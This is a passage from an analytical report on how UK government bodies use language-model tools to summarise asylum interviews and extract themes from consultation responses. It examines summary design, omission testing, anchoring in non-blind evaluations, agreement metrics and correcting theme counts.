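It is also unclear whether officials now decide cases faster. Electronic Immigration Network reports that, by the Open Rights Group's calculation, monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These figures don't show that the tool slows officials down. Bot Mutiny reports that the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June, so officials had fewer cases to decide, and staffing may also have changed.

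Bot Mutiny reports that the Home Office told WIRED it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations. Those evaluations may soon be out of date because OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4 in January, and both asylum tools use a model from that family. If the department has to switch ACS to another model, it will need to test the summaries again before officials use them, since a newer model may make fewer errors overall but leave out different facts.

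### Choosing what the summary looks like

Suppose an asylum applicant says in her interview that soldiers came to her house in March and again in May. The second time, they asked for her brother by name. She went to the police, who refused to record her complaint. She also mentions an uncle in the capital.

A summary can quote the applicant's answers or describe them in new prose. Prose is shorter and easier to read, and it can combine an account scattered over twenty answers. But each time the model rewords something, it can change the meaning. Quotations limit this risk, because ordinary software can confirm that every quoted sentence appears in the transcript word for word. They can still mislead out of context, especially when the answer is only "yes", so the summary should include the interviewer's question too. Quotations are better for anything an official may rely on to accept or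 refuse a claim. Prose is good enough for background, such as where the applicant lived and when she travelled.

Each statement in a summary should link to the passage it came from, whatever the summary's style. To build this, developers number the questions in the transcript and instruct the model to put the relevant numbers after each statement. Software then checks that those numbers exist and displays the passage next to the statement when the official clicks on it. A link can pass this check and still point to an irrelevant passage, so officials have to read the passages they open.

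The Home Office left such references out of the pilot version of ACS to keep the tool technically simple. Some users said the lack of references was why it saved them so little time, so links could make officials faster as well as more careful. The department's other asylum tool, Asylum Policy Search, does provide references in its answers about conditions in a country, and officials must open the full policy document before relying on an answer. In a pilot with 50 users and a comparison group of 30, it saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Its users were not noticeably more confident than ACS users, though. In the survey, 79% were confident that its information was accurate, while 77% of ACS users apparently had full confidence in their summaries. The reason to include links is that they make checking easier, even if they don't make officials more confident.

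Fixed headings help officials notice gaps. If a summary in free prose leaves out any mention of the police, the official may not notice, but an empty space under a heading such as "Attempts to get protection" prompts them to check the transcript. Headings for an asylum interview might cover the people the applicant fears, past harm, attempts to get protection, whether the applicant could live elsewhere in the country, and family members in a similar position. The instructions should allow the model to write "not found in the transcript", since a model that has to fill every heading may invent something. They should also include a heading for important facts that don't fit under the others.

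The right headings depend on what officials will do with the summary. ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman, gives the example of a meeting summary that records the final consensus and action points but omits the dissenting opinions. That would be enough for someone who only needs to know what to do next, but not for someone reviewing the decision. Officials should therefore not use a summary made for scheduling interviews to decide claims.

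The summary should also leave out judgments about credibility. If it describes the applicant's account as "inconsistent" or "vague", the official starts the transcript looking for signs that the applicant is lying. Even "claimed" instead of "said" can suggest doubt. When two answers conflict, the summary can quote both with their question numbers and leave the official to decide whether the conflict matters. Some officials would find it useful to have software search for contradictions, and this could be fair to applicants if officials then asked them to explain. But an official should run such a search only after forming her own view, and the search should also look for details that support the account.

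### Reading the transcript first

Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a summary is likely to influence officials less if they read the transcript first. They can then use the summary to check their memory, whereas officials who start with the summary may use the transcript only to confirm it.

The simplest arrangement is to keep the summary hidden until the official has read the transcript and noted the facts that seem most important, for which five lines are enough. She then checks whether the summary omits any of those facts. If it contains something she missed, she can follow the link and reread that passage.

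This saves no time on the first reading, so managers may object that it defeats the purpose of the tool. The official can still save time, as the pilot users described, by using the summary as a refresher when she returns to the case a month later. If that doesn't justify the cost of the tool, the expected savings must have depended on officials not reading the transcript properly.

Doshi-Velez and Glassman also suggest showing officials what the summary left out of the transcript. Most omissions are harmless, so software could group the omitted passages by subject. An official could then dismiss greetings and explanations of the procedure at a glance and notice that one group concerns the applicant's brother. The two researchers warn against relying on a second AI summary of the omitted material, because it too can be wrong while sounding certain. For a single transcript, it may be enough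 to shade the passages that the summary links to, so that the official can see at once if ten pages in the middle contributed nothing.

### Testing for omissions

A test for omissions has to start from the transcript:

1. Select transcripts from closed cases, including long interviews and a range of nationalities and types of claim.
2. Have two experienced officials read each transcript, without seeing a summary, and separately list the *material facts*, meaning those that could affect the decision, with their question numbers.
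3. Have the two officials agree on a final checklist, and don't change it afterwards.
4. Generate the summary, and mark each fact on the checklist as correct, weakened, distorted or missing.
5. Check the summary for anything that is not in the transcript.

The officials have to finish the checklist before anyone sees the summary. Otherwise, they will tend to list the facts that the summary contains, which would inflate the tool's score, as happened with GPT-4 in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

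For the invented interview, part of the marked checklist might look like this:

| Material fact | Question | Wording in the summary | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers came to her house in March and again in May | 34, 52 | "Soldiers came to her house" | Weakened |
| The second time, they asked for her brother by name | 53 | None | Missing |
| The police refused to record her complaint | 61 | "She complained to the police" | Distorted |
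| She has an uncle in the capital | 70 | "She has an uncle in the capital" | Correct |

Every sentence in this summary is true, so it could get a good score for factual consistency. But an official who read only the summary would probably refuse the claim, because all three of its faults count against the applicant. The official would see a single visit by soldiers with no sign that they were looking for anyone in particular, a police force that seemed willing to help, and a relative the applicant could live with in another city.

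Averages can hide such omissions. Suppose each checklist has 12 facts, and the tool includes each fact correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, only 54% of summaries will have all 12 facts right. Even at 99%, about one summary in nine will have at least one fact missing or wrong. A public body should therefore report the share of summaries with a critical error, as well as the average share of facts that the tool included. It should also decide what share is acceptable before it sees the results.

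The size of the test limits what a good result can prove. If 50 summaries contain no critical errors, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, or 2% with 150 summaries. Neither test would show much about a type of claim that appears only twice in the sample. The Home Office acknowledged that its pilots were too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants.

A large department can spare the staff time for this work. If each transcript takes 72 minutes to read, two officials will need a combined total of about 120 hours to read 50 each, plus some time to agree on the lists and mark the summaries. If the tool does save 23 minutes per case, the department will recover those 120 hours after about 313 cases.

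Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that tests like this can show that a summarisation tool is bad but not that it is good, because case files vary too much and different users need different facts. They want officials to check each summary when they use it. The five-line note is a small-scale way to do this. If officials save their notes, the public body also has a running record of the facts its tool tends to leave out, with almost no extra work.

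### Judges who use summaries

Judge Christopher McNall of the UK's First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) used AI to summarise the documents before him in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). He had to decide which documents the UK tax authority should disclose in eleven appeals about offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. He explained that he treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and said that he evaluated the arguments entirely himself.

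McNall also explained why the case was suitable. He decided it on written submissions, without a hearing. He heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. A handful of documents, which he could read himself, set out the parties' positions in full. An asylum claim differs on nearly every point and often depends on whether the official believes one person's spoken account.

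The judge thought it appropriate to disclose his use of AI, although judges generally don't have to describe their preparatory work. The disclosure gave the parties a useful safeguard, because they had written the submissions and could tell from his published reasons if he had misunderstood them, and could then apply for permission to appeal. Nobody outside the tribunal can check the summaries, because the decision does not reproduce them. But his reasons refer to the parties' arguments and correspondence, and would still make sense without the summaries.

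Immigration judges may now use AI in cases where credibility matters. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that they are approved to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to produce case outlines, timelines and summaries of the evidence. They may also use it to list the issues in dispute and insert them into a decision template. Judges are instructed not to use AI for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their judgments.

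The line between preparation and analysis is hard to draw here. A timeline is easy to check against its source documents, but a list of disputed issues determines which questions the judge will answer. If the list leaves out the applicant's fear of being identified through her brother, the template will have no space for it. Judges could reduce this risk by writing their own list from the parties' submissions, then comparing it with Copilot's, or by asking both sides to confirm the list at the start of the hearing.

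Judges can also ask Copilot whether a draft decision has dealt with all the points in the summaries of the evidence and submissions. This could catch a point that the judge forgot to address, but not one that the summaries omitted. The judge would have to compare the draft with the original evidence, including the interview transcript, to find an omitted point.

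## Extracting arguments from consultation responses

Officials cannot read 50,000 consultation responses in the week before a minister wants the results. They can open any response but have time for only some, so whether the extracted arguments stay advisory depends on which responses they open and what they can still change afterwards.

Two UK government tools, DSIT's Consult and the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), follow much the same procedure. The Department for Transport developed CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Officials have used CAT on about 200,000 responses, according to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

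| Step | What the software settles | What officials can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Theme generation | Which points become themes, and which of them it merges | The background information they give it |
| Sign-off | Which themes officials see first | The whole list: they can add, remove, merge, split or reword themes |
| Theme mapping | Which themes it attaches to each response | Any label on a response they open |
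| Report | The counts and the ranking | Which views to describe, in what words and with which quotations |

### Generating the themes

Officials first give Consult the question and some background on the policy. Before extracting topics, Consult labels each response as for or against the proposal and batches responses by label. It later rewords the merged topics to make them neutral, as DSIT explains in its record of the tool.

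Neutral wording stops the list from favouring one side, but it can put opposite arguments under one heading. In a consultation on licensing cosmetic clinics, "licensing will close good clinics" and "licensing will close dangerous clinics" could both become "effect on clinics". A minister could learn very little from a count of 300 for that theme until officials separated the responses for licensing from those against it.

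CAT runs the same responses through Google's Gemini models several times, in a different random order each time, because a model's results can depend on where a response appears in a long input. Each pass produces its own themes, and another round merges them. CAT also adds a short explanation to each theme and merger, so officials can trace a final theme back to the earlier ones. A model writes these explanations, so they can be wrong, but they help officials find mergers that need checking.

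If officials ask, CAT produces separate lists for different groups, such as organisations and members of the public. A point that 40 bus companies make could otherwise be overlooked among 20,000 letters from passengers.

Someone also has to decide how broad a theme should be. For example, CAT users struggled to choose between one theme on accessible travel and a separate theme for each mode of transport. The choice affects the ranking. If 300 responses mention accessible travel, it may be the second most common theme. If officials split it into trains, buses and taxis, with 100 responses each, the new themes may all fall outside the top ten.

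### Signing off the list

The software can match responses only to themes on the final list, so a point missing from the list is not counted, even if 1,000 people raised it. This makes approving the list the most important task officials have in this process.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how sign-off worked in Consult's first live trial, a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. For each question, Consult produced a short list of themes, the longer list it had condensed, and example responses. An official read both lists and discussed with colleagues which themes to merge, split, add or reword. An engineer made the changes, and the group repeated the process until everyone agreed. Three examples were too few to judge a theme by, so the engineers raised the number to ten per theme.

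Officials based some changes on what they needed to decide. For example, they split a theme on "all protected characteristics" (age, disability and the other traits that equality law covers) into one theme for each characteristic.

The officials found sign-off exhausting. Each round was as hard as the last, every change produced new documents, and they feared that the list had to be perfect because they couldn't edit it later. When they then checked the mapping, they used the label "Other" 793 times, while Consult had used it only 47 times. Some of their labels were mistakes or a way to record general disapproval, but others marked important points that had no theme. The officials later found that most of these missing points had been on Consult's original long list and had disappeared as it was shortened.

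Afterwards, the officials advised other departments to trust Consult's themes more and change them less. Their experience is a good reason to keep more of the long list, but officials should still look for points that are on neither list. In the earlier study of policy interviews, experts who started from a model's list ended up with far fewer topics than those who started without one. At least one official should therefore read a sample of responses and write her own list before reading Consult's.

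The team behind Consult changed the procedure for the Department for Work and Pensions' later consultation on disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), officials worked from the long list, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes after the first round of mapping checks. This is better, because people often notice what a list lacks only when they try to use it. The department had generated its themes before the consultation closed, so reviewers later checked 200 more responses to each question to make sure the themes still fitted.

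In the main round of checking, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above", an option that Consult did not have. The Incubator for AI reasonably took this as reassurance that the list was not missing a common theme. But 4.5% of the round's 70,738 responses is about 3,200, which could include several points that hundreds of people raised. The reviewers found these responses only by reading them. A department that plans to read fewer should at least give the software a "None of the above" option and check what it puts there, although Consult's 47 uses of "Other" in Scotland suggest that the software would miss many such responses.

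Officials using CAT can also remove themes they consider unimportant for the policy. This is sensible for trivial themes, but it would also let a team delete inconvenient ones. CAT's reviewers have to write a comment justifying each theme they keep, and they should do the same for each theme they delete.

### How many responses to read

CAT's reviewers read a random sample of responses alongside the list to see whether a main theme is missing. The Department for Transport built a calculator that suggests how many to read. In its example, for a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each found in at least 5% of responses, reviewers would read 120 responses to be 95% confident that every theme appears at least once in the sample.

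A simple calculation gives a similar result. If 5% of responses raise a theme, the chance that none of 120 randomly chosen responses raises it is 0.95^120, or about 0.2%. With 15 such themes, the chance of missing at least one is about 3%. A sample of this size is much more likely to miss rarer themes.

| Share of responses that raise the theme | Expected mentions in 120 responses | Chance of no mention in 120 | Responses to read for a 95% chance of at least one mention |
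|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 0.2% | About 60 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 30% | About 300 |
| 0.3% | 0.4 | 70% | About 1,000 |

The last row matches the earlier example of the rural bus routes, in which 60 of 20,000 responses mentioned patients travelling to dialysis.

Even when a theme appears in the sample, the reviewer has to recognise it. She will probably notice a point that comes up six times. But a theme in 1% of responses will come up at most once in about two samples out of three, and she could easily dismiss a single mention as one person's complaint.

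The department took the 5% threshold from a market research company and acknowledges that the results are sensitive to it. It tells reviewers to treat the suggested number as a starting point and to continue if they are still finding new themes. They read every response in consultations with fewer than 50.

Campaign letters make a random sample of responses less useful. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 responses are copies of one letter. A sample of 120 would then contain only about 24 individually written responses. A theme in 5% of the individually written responses would appear in 1% of all responses, and the sample would have about a 30% chance of missing it, compared with 0.2% if all 120 were individually written. Officials should group the copies first, read the campaign letter once, and draw the sample from the remaining responses.

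### Protecting a rare objection

A sample big enough to find the main themes will miss many rare ones, which can include an objection that should stop a policy. CAT therefore produces a second list of what the Department for Transport calls *golden insights*, themes that only a few people raise but that matter for the policy. Officials review this list too, and CAT then identifies the responses behind each insight. In a pilot on the rules for booking driving tests, each question averaged about 25,600 responses, and its final lists averaged 16 main themes and 64 golden insights.

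Golden insights list rare points that would probably be left out otherwise. But a model chooses them, and it may miss the decisive ones. For example, an objection that a new booking rule conflicts with an existing contract might look like a minor technical remark to anyone who hasn't read the contract. Some CAT users also asked for clearer guidance on how golden insights differ from main themes. More generally, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research showing that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority views.

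To reduce the risk, the policy team and its lawyers can list the facts that would make the proposal unlawful, unsafe or unworkable before they open the results, then search the original responses for them. CAT can also flag responses that contain technical expertise, concrete proposals, personal experiences or the perspectives of disabled people. Officials should read these in full, because one engineer's letter may contain the only explanation of why a proposal would fail.

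US agencies face the same difficulty when they invite comments on proposed regulations. Enríquez and colleagues note that agencies struggle to find what matters in huge volumes of comments, many of which are duplicates. Software that groups the duplicates would leave staff more time for the rest. Agencies also need to catch rare objections, because they have a legal duty to respond to significant comments, however few people make them, and a court can set aside a regulation if the agency doesn't respond.

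### Mapping themes to responses

Once officials have approved the list, the software compares every response with it. Consult gives a reason for each theme it assigns. CAT uses several models and assigns a theme only if a majority of them agree. This removes some random errors, but models from the same family can make the same mistake. Reviewers found that CAT sometimes mistook criticism for support or the reverse, and sometimes assigned a related theme that the response did not clearly raise.

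Officials can change any label, but only if they open the response. In the Scottish trial they checked every response because it was Consult's first live use, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. The Department for Transport has made a formal check of CAT's mapping optional. It argues that officials' time is better spent on the theme list and on reading responses while they write the report. This is reasonable if the report describes views in broad terms, which a modest number of wrong labels won't change, but much harder to defend if the report gives exact percentages.

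DSIT acknowledges concerns about how departments can use AI and still make sure that all responses are properly read and considered. UK courts expect a public body to consider responses conscientiously, although a minister doesn't have to read each one personally. An official who has read a sample, the expert submissions and the rare objections can explain to a court how the responses were considered much better than one who has seen only a dashboard.

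Errors can also arise before the mapping begins. CAT's first live pilot used 377 responses from residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, to a transport survey. Government translators had put the responses into English, so checking CAT's labels against the English text could not reveal a mistranslation. Some respondents may also word their answers to manipulate the analysis, and the department has been testing CAT against this.

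### Reporting views without counting votes

Both tools give officials a count for each theme, which makes the themes easy to rank. But people choose whether to respond to a consultation, and those who expect to lose from a proposal have more reason to do so. The counts therefore don't measure what share of the public holds a view, though a minister who sees that 47% of responses oppose a plan and 12% support it will naturally think of an opinion poll or a vote.

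Campaigns distort the counts further. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses to its call for evidence, and 48,345 of them (96%) came through four campaigns. Many people cared enough to take part, but the numbers also reflect the size of each organisation's mailing list. Officials should report a campaign as one set of arguments with a stated number of supporters, separately from the other responses. The Department for Work and Pensions kept one campaign's responses separate.

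How often people make a point is also a poor measure of its importance. Of the 1,650 people who told the commission in what capacity they were responding, 73% were members of the public and fewer than 1% represented a regulator. If one regulator explains that nobody could enforce a proposed rule, ministers need to know this more than that another thousand people want cleaner rivers.

Exact percentages hide these problems. According to the commission's summary, 19% of responses to one question mentioned nationalisation. The question invited people who had chosen "other" as their top priority to explain, and 361 did, so 19% is about 69 people. A reader who remembers only the percentage and the 50,000 responses could think that more than 9,000 people mentioned it.

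The guidance for CAT users recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt". But a team could describe almost anything as "dominant", and readers couldn't check. The best solution is probably to use words in the main text and publish the counts in an annex, with the number of people who answered each question and an explanation of how officials counted campaign letters.

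CAT also calculates a confidence interval for each percentage. The interval covers only the variation between comparable samples of responses, and doesn't account for wrong labels or for who chose to respond. For 47% of 25,600 responses, it would run from about 46.4% to 47.6%, a range so narrow that readers can easily overestimate how accurate the figure is.

Wrong labels can matter much more than the interval suggests. On one question in the Scottish trial, Consult assigned its most common theme to 318 responses and its second to 277. Reviewers corrected these counts to 250 and 329, which made the second theme the most common. Makinson and colleagues found that most themes moved very little in the rankings, so a broad description of the main views would still have been accurate after the corrections, but a headline about the most common view would have been wrong.

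### Savings and the cost of review

The most widely quoted figures come from the water review. Consult sorted over 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. That is about half a penny and less than two seconds of checking per response, so the experts can have read only a small part of the responses.

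The figures leave out a good deal of other work, so the software did not do the whole analysis in two hours. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. The commission also had to deal separately with two of the campaigns, which sent more than 4,000 responses between them, because they had not followed its questionnaire. This was the right way to treat them.

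DSIT has also reported that Consult was 400 times cheaper than using people. That figure comes from a test in which Consult took three minutes to label a set of responses and people took six hours. It doesn't include the work of signing off the themes, which the Scottish officials found demanding.

The government hopes Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. It also estimates that processing consultation responses now costs £20 million, so departments could save the full amount only if officials did no analysis themselves. The Department for Transport is more cautious about CAT. It estimates a saving of 50–70% on a medium-sized consultation, which has about 15,000 responses and costs £80,000 to £100,000. Across its roughly 55 consultations a year, this would save between £1.5 million and £4 million. For the work CAT has already done, the department calculates savings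 by assuming that people would otherwise have analysed every response rigorously. But departments sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, so the real saving may be smaller.

The department expects to save at least £40,000 on a medium-sized consultation, which would pay for a more careful review many times over. CAT users took an average of 160 minutes to review the themes against 100 responses. At that rate, a sample of 120 takes a little over three hours per question, and a sample of 300, which would probably include a theme that 1% of people raised, takes eight. For a consultation with ten questions, the larger sample would add about 48 hours of work.

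Officials can also use the software only to check their own work. For a consultation on the future of Britain's railways, they analysed the responses by hand and then compared their themes with CAT's. This saves no time, but it can reveal themes they overlooked, and they read the responses before seeing what the software found.

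## Testing an extraction tool against independent human work

The officials who analysed the railway consultation by hand could have used their work to test CAT fairly, because they finished before they saw the tool's themes. Most tests of extraction tools are less independent, because reviewers correct the tool's labels and evaluators count the corrections. This is quicker than labelling every response from scratch, but the score partly depends on how readily reviewers accept the tool's labels.

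### What the scores measure

Suppose a tool assigns themes A and B to a response, and a reviewer decides that the right themes are A, B and C. Both of the tool's labels are right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the three right labels, so its recall is 0.67. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ 1.67 = 0.8

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a tool can't get a good score by attaching every theme to every response. If only two of 15 themes were right, such a tool would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.13, and its F1 score would be 0.24.

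The evaluations of Consult and CAT both calculate F1 for each response and average the results, but they treat responses without any themes differently. Consult's evaluators leave them out, while CAT's give the tool full marks if it correctly assigns no themes. A small difference between the two tools' scores therefore means little.

Cohen's kappa discounts chance agreement and doesn't assume that either labeller is right:

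kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The discount for chance agreement matters because most themes are absent from most responses. Suppose a human coder finds parking in 10 out of 100 responses. A tool that never assigns the theme agrees with the coder on the other 90, so its raw agreement is 90%, but its kappa is 0. Now suppose two people each find parking in 10 responses, but only five are the same. They also agree on 90 responses, five with the theme and 85 without it. By chance they would agree on 82%, so their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

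The Department for Transport points out that kappa can be unduly low when a theme is rare, and that it is calculated as if people guess when they are unsure, which professional analysts seldom do. The verbal scales for interpreting kappa also differ, so 0.71 is "substantial" agreement on one scale and only "moderate" on a stricter one. Reporting kappa, raw agreement, precision and recall together is safest.

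### CAT's blind and non-blind results

In a *blind evaluation*, people produce the reference answers without seeing the tool's output. In a *non-blind evaluation*, people correct the tool's output, and the corrected version becomes the reference. The Department for Transport tested CAT's theme mapping both ways.

| | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
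| Who answered the questions | Mostly paid crowdworkers | Respondents to a driving test consultation and residents of Kharkiv |
| Who wrote the themes | People | CAT, with changes by officials |
| Who produced the reference labels | Mostly crowdworkers, three per response, by majority vote | Social researchers, who corrected CAT's labels |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
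| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Anchoring could explain part of the gap. If a response says "I gave up waiting and bought a car", a coder working alone might label it "unreliable service". But if CAT has already labelled it "infrequent service", a reviewer may accept that as close enough. The blind test would record a wrong label and a missing one, while the non-blind test would record perfect agreement. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, this kind of influence alone raised GPT-4's score from 0.47 to 0.79.

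CAT's figures can't show how much of the gap comes from anchoring, because almost everything else differed between the tests too. The non-blind test used real consultations, trained researchers and themes that CAT had helped to write, which may be easier for it to apply. The department had also upgraded the model and improved the method before the driving test consultation. To isolate anchoring, the department would have to give the same responses and themes to two randomly chosen groups of coders and show CAT's labels to only one group.

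The blind score also has limits. Only 600 of the 9,098 responses came from a real consultation. CAT's F1 scores on the three questions from that consultation were 0.71, 0.86 and 0.90, so it may do better on real responses than the overall score suggests. But the department used the blind datasets while developing CAT, and it acknowledges that this could have indirectly tuned the tool to them.

The department also compared CAT's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. CAT's agreement was slightly higher on the eight questions that crowdworkers had both answered and labelled. It was also higher on the Kharkiv survey, with a kappa of 0.92 against 0.75 between people, but there the researchers had started from CAT's labels and corrected them. The remaining question came from a national transport consultation, and two of the department's researchers had separately labelled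 50 responses to it. Their kappa was 0.77, while CAT's agreement with the human labels was 0.60. This is a single question and a small sample, but it comes closest to the comparison a department needs.

### Testing the theme list

The mapping scores don't measure theme generation, because in both tests people had settled the list of themes before CAT applied it. The Department for Transport cites earlier research in which language models and people separately wrote their own themes and applied them. The best F1 score in that research was only 0.45, because themes missed at the start were also missing from the mapping.

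In its blind test of theme generation, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes people had identified, a recall of 75%. Recall on individual questions ranged from 57% to 85%. Only half of CAT's themes matched one on the human list. Some of the rest may have been real points people had overlooked or thought too minor, and CAT may have made up others. The evaluation can't show which were which, because a language model decided which themes matched. That model was imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.8 in its developers' tests.

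In the live pilots, officials reviewed CAT's list alongside a sample of responses, and recall rose to 90%. For the driving test consultation it rounded to 100%, so reviewers added almost no main themes. The department attributes the better results there to its improvements to CAT. Reviewers may also have found it hard to think of missing themes with a plausible list in front of them.

The evaluation concludes that, with human review, the chance of finding every true main theme "approaches 100%". But in the live pilots, the true themes were whichever ones remained on the list after review, so a theme that both CAT and the reviewers missed could not lower the score.

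### Consult's test on the benefits consultation

The Incubator for AI ran a much larger test of Consult on the Department for Work and Pensions' disability benefits consultation, with 125 reviewers and 17 questions. In the first phase, two reviewers separately checked Consult's labels on the same 17,000 responses. Their final labels had an F1 score of 0.710 against each other. In the second phase, reviewers checked 70,738 responses, with one reviewer per response, and Consult's labels scored 0.816 against the reviewers' corrected ones.

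The evaluators reasoned that theme mapping is subjective, so there is no single correct set of labels, and the fair standard is how closely two people agree. Consult's labels matched a reviewer's more closely than two reviewers' labels matched each other, so the evaluators concluded that the tool was at least as good as a human process.

Their standard is sensible, but the test doesn't support the conclusion, because every reviewer started from Consult's labels. Suppose Consult labels 100 responses and gets 40 wrong. One reviewer corrects 20 of the errors, and a second corrects the other 20. Each reviewer now agrees with Consult on 80 responses, but they agree with each other on only 60. Consult appears more reliable than the reviewers, even though every change they made was right.

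This result would be less likely if the errors were obvious, since both reviewers would then correct the same ones and agree with each other. It is therefore some evidence that Consult made few obvious errors.

The evaluators also took the two scores from different phases, and policy experts had given more feedback on the themes in between. A separate test on responses from a campaign website shows how much scores can change between phases. In the first phase, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Comparing 0.86 with the first phase's 0.48 would make Consult look far better than people, although it did slightly worse than them in the first phase. The jump may be due to clearer themes, different reviewers or a growing habit of accepting the labels.

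The low scores in the first phase show that reviewers were willing to overrule Consult. In the main consultation, they added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so in their judgment Consult had assigned too few overall. CAT erred in the opposite direction in its blind test, where it assigned more themes than the human coders did. A department therefore can't assume that every tool's counts are wrong in the same direction.

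The human standard also varies between tests. In the Scottish trial, Makinson and colleagues reported an F1 score of 0.76 for Consult and compared it with a score of 0.81 between two reviewers in an earlier evaluation. Consult scored below people by that standard but above them by the later one of 0.710. The comparison is fair only if the tool and the people label the same responses using the same set of themes.

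### What the rankings support

The evaluators' stronger argument is that the order of the themes matters more to policy than exact counts. The Incubator for AI considers it worse for the top theme to drop to third place than for its count to fall from 300 to 280. The evaluators compared the order of 140 themes before and after the reviewers' changes. On average, themes moved half a place, and only four moved more than two places. On five of the 17 questions, the order didn't change.

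These rankings are also non-blind, but CAT's blind test independently supports them. The test used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The Department for Transport reports an average correlation of 0.86 between CAT's ranking and the human one, and at least 0.80 on nine of the 11 questions. The lowest was 0.51, on a question where many themes were almost equally common, so a few different labels could reorder them.

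A minister can therefore put some trust in a statement that cost was among the most common concerns and parking was not. The evidence for ranking two themes with similar counts is much weaker. The evidence also doesn't cover rare objections, because the benefits test left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses.

### Correcting a count

If a department knows a tool's precision and recall for a particular theme, it can estimate how many responses really raise it:

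true share = tool's share × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a tool finds a theme in 30% of 10,000 responses, with a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.90 for that theme. Of the 3,000 responses it labelled, 71%, or 2,130, raise the theme. Those are 90% of all the responses that raise it, so the full number is 2,130 ÷ 0.90, or about 2,367, which makes the true share about 24%.

These values for a single theme are invented. They happen to equal CAT's overall precision and recall in the blind test, but those are averages across responses and can't be used to correct the count for any particular theme. Makinson and colleagues' counts for the two most common themes on one question in the Scottish trial show why.

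| | Theme A | Theme B |
|---|---|---|
| Consult's count | 318 | 277 |
| Labels reviewers removed | 84 | 18 |
| Labels reviewers added | 16 | 70 |
| Reviewers' count | 250 | 329 |
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Consult assigned theme A too often and theme B too rarely. Using each theme's own precision and recall, the formula changes theme A's count from 318 to 250 and theme B's from 277 to 329, which puts theme B first. These results have to match the reviewers' counts here, because the precision and recall come from the same corrections. If a department used the combined precision and recall for both themes, it would multiply each count by about 0.97 and get 309 and 270, which would wrongly keep theme A first.

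A department would estimate precision and recall from a random sample of responses to the same consultation, labelled by people who hadn't seen the tool's output. It shouldn't reuse values from an earlier consultation, because precision changes with how common a theme is. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate recall for uncommon themes. In a sample of 300, a theme that 5% of people raise will appear about 15 times. If the tool finds 13 of those, its estimated recall is 87%, but the true figure could be from about 60% to 98%.

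With a larger sample, the department may not need the tool's count. If people label 1,000 randomly chosen responses and find a theme in 24%, the margin of error is under three percentage points. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested several ways of using machine labels in statistical analysis. Without correction, the analyses falsely reported effects 30% to 38% of the time, compared with an accepted rate of 5%. One correction method brought the rate back to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones.

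### Why the tool's own uncertainty figures don't help

CAT's confidence intervals would not reveal the difference between 30% and 24%. CAT calculates them by *bootstrapping*. It draws 1,000 random samples from the labelled responses, with some responses appearing more than once and others not at all, and works out the theme's share in each sample. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

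A wrongly labelled response keeps its wrong label in every sample, so the results cluster around 30% instead of the true share of 24%. With 10,000 responses, the interval would run from about 29.1% to 30.9%. More responses would narrow the interval but not move it closer to the true share.

The Department for Transport had hoped to use the model's own confidence instead. When the model answers "True" or "False" to whether a response raises a theme, developers can see the probability it calculated for that answer. They expected lower probabilities for wrong answers, but the model gave a probability near 100% to every answer they tested, including those that human reviewers considered wrong. The department explains that the probability measures how likely the model is to produce the word "True" after a given instruction, not how likely the label is to be right.

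Disagreement between CAT's models may be more useful, because a person could check the labels with close votes. The department suggests this as future work, though these checks would miss errors that all the models share.

### Checking for errors by group

A tool can be accurate on average and still misread some groups more than others. Suppose 20% of native English speakers and 20% of non-native speakers complain about ticket machines. If the tool finds 90% of the complaints from native speakers but only 70% of those from non-native speakers, it will report complaint rates of 18% and 14%. Officials might then conclude that the machines are less of a problem for non-native speakers.

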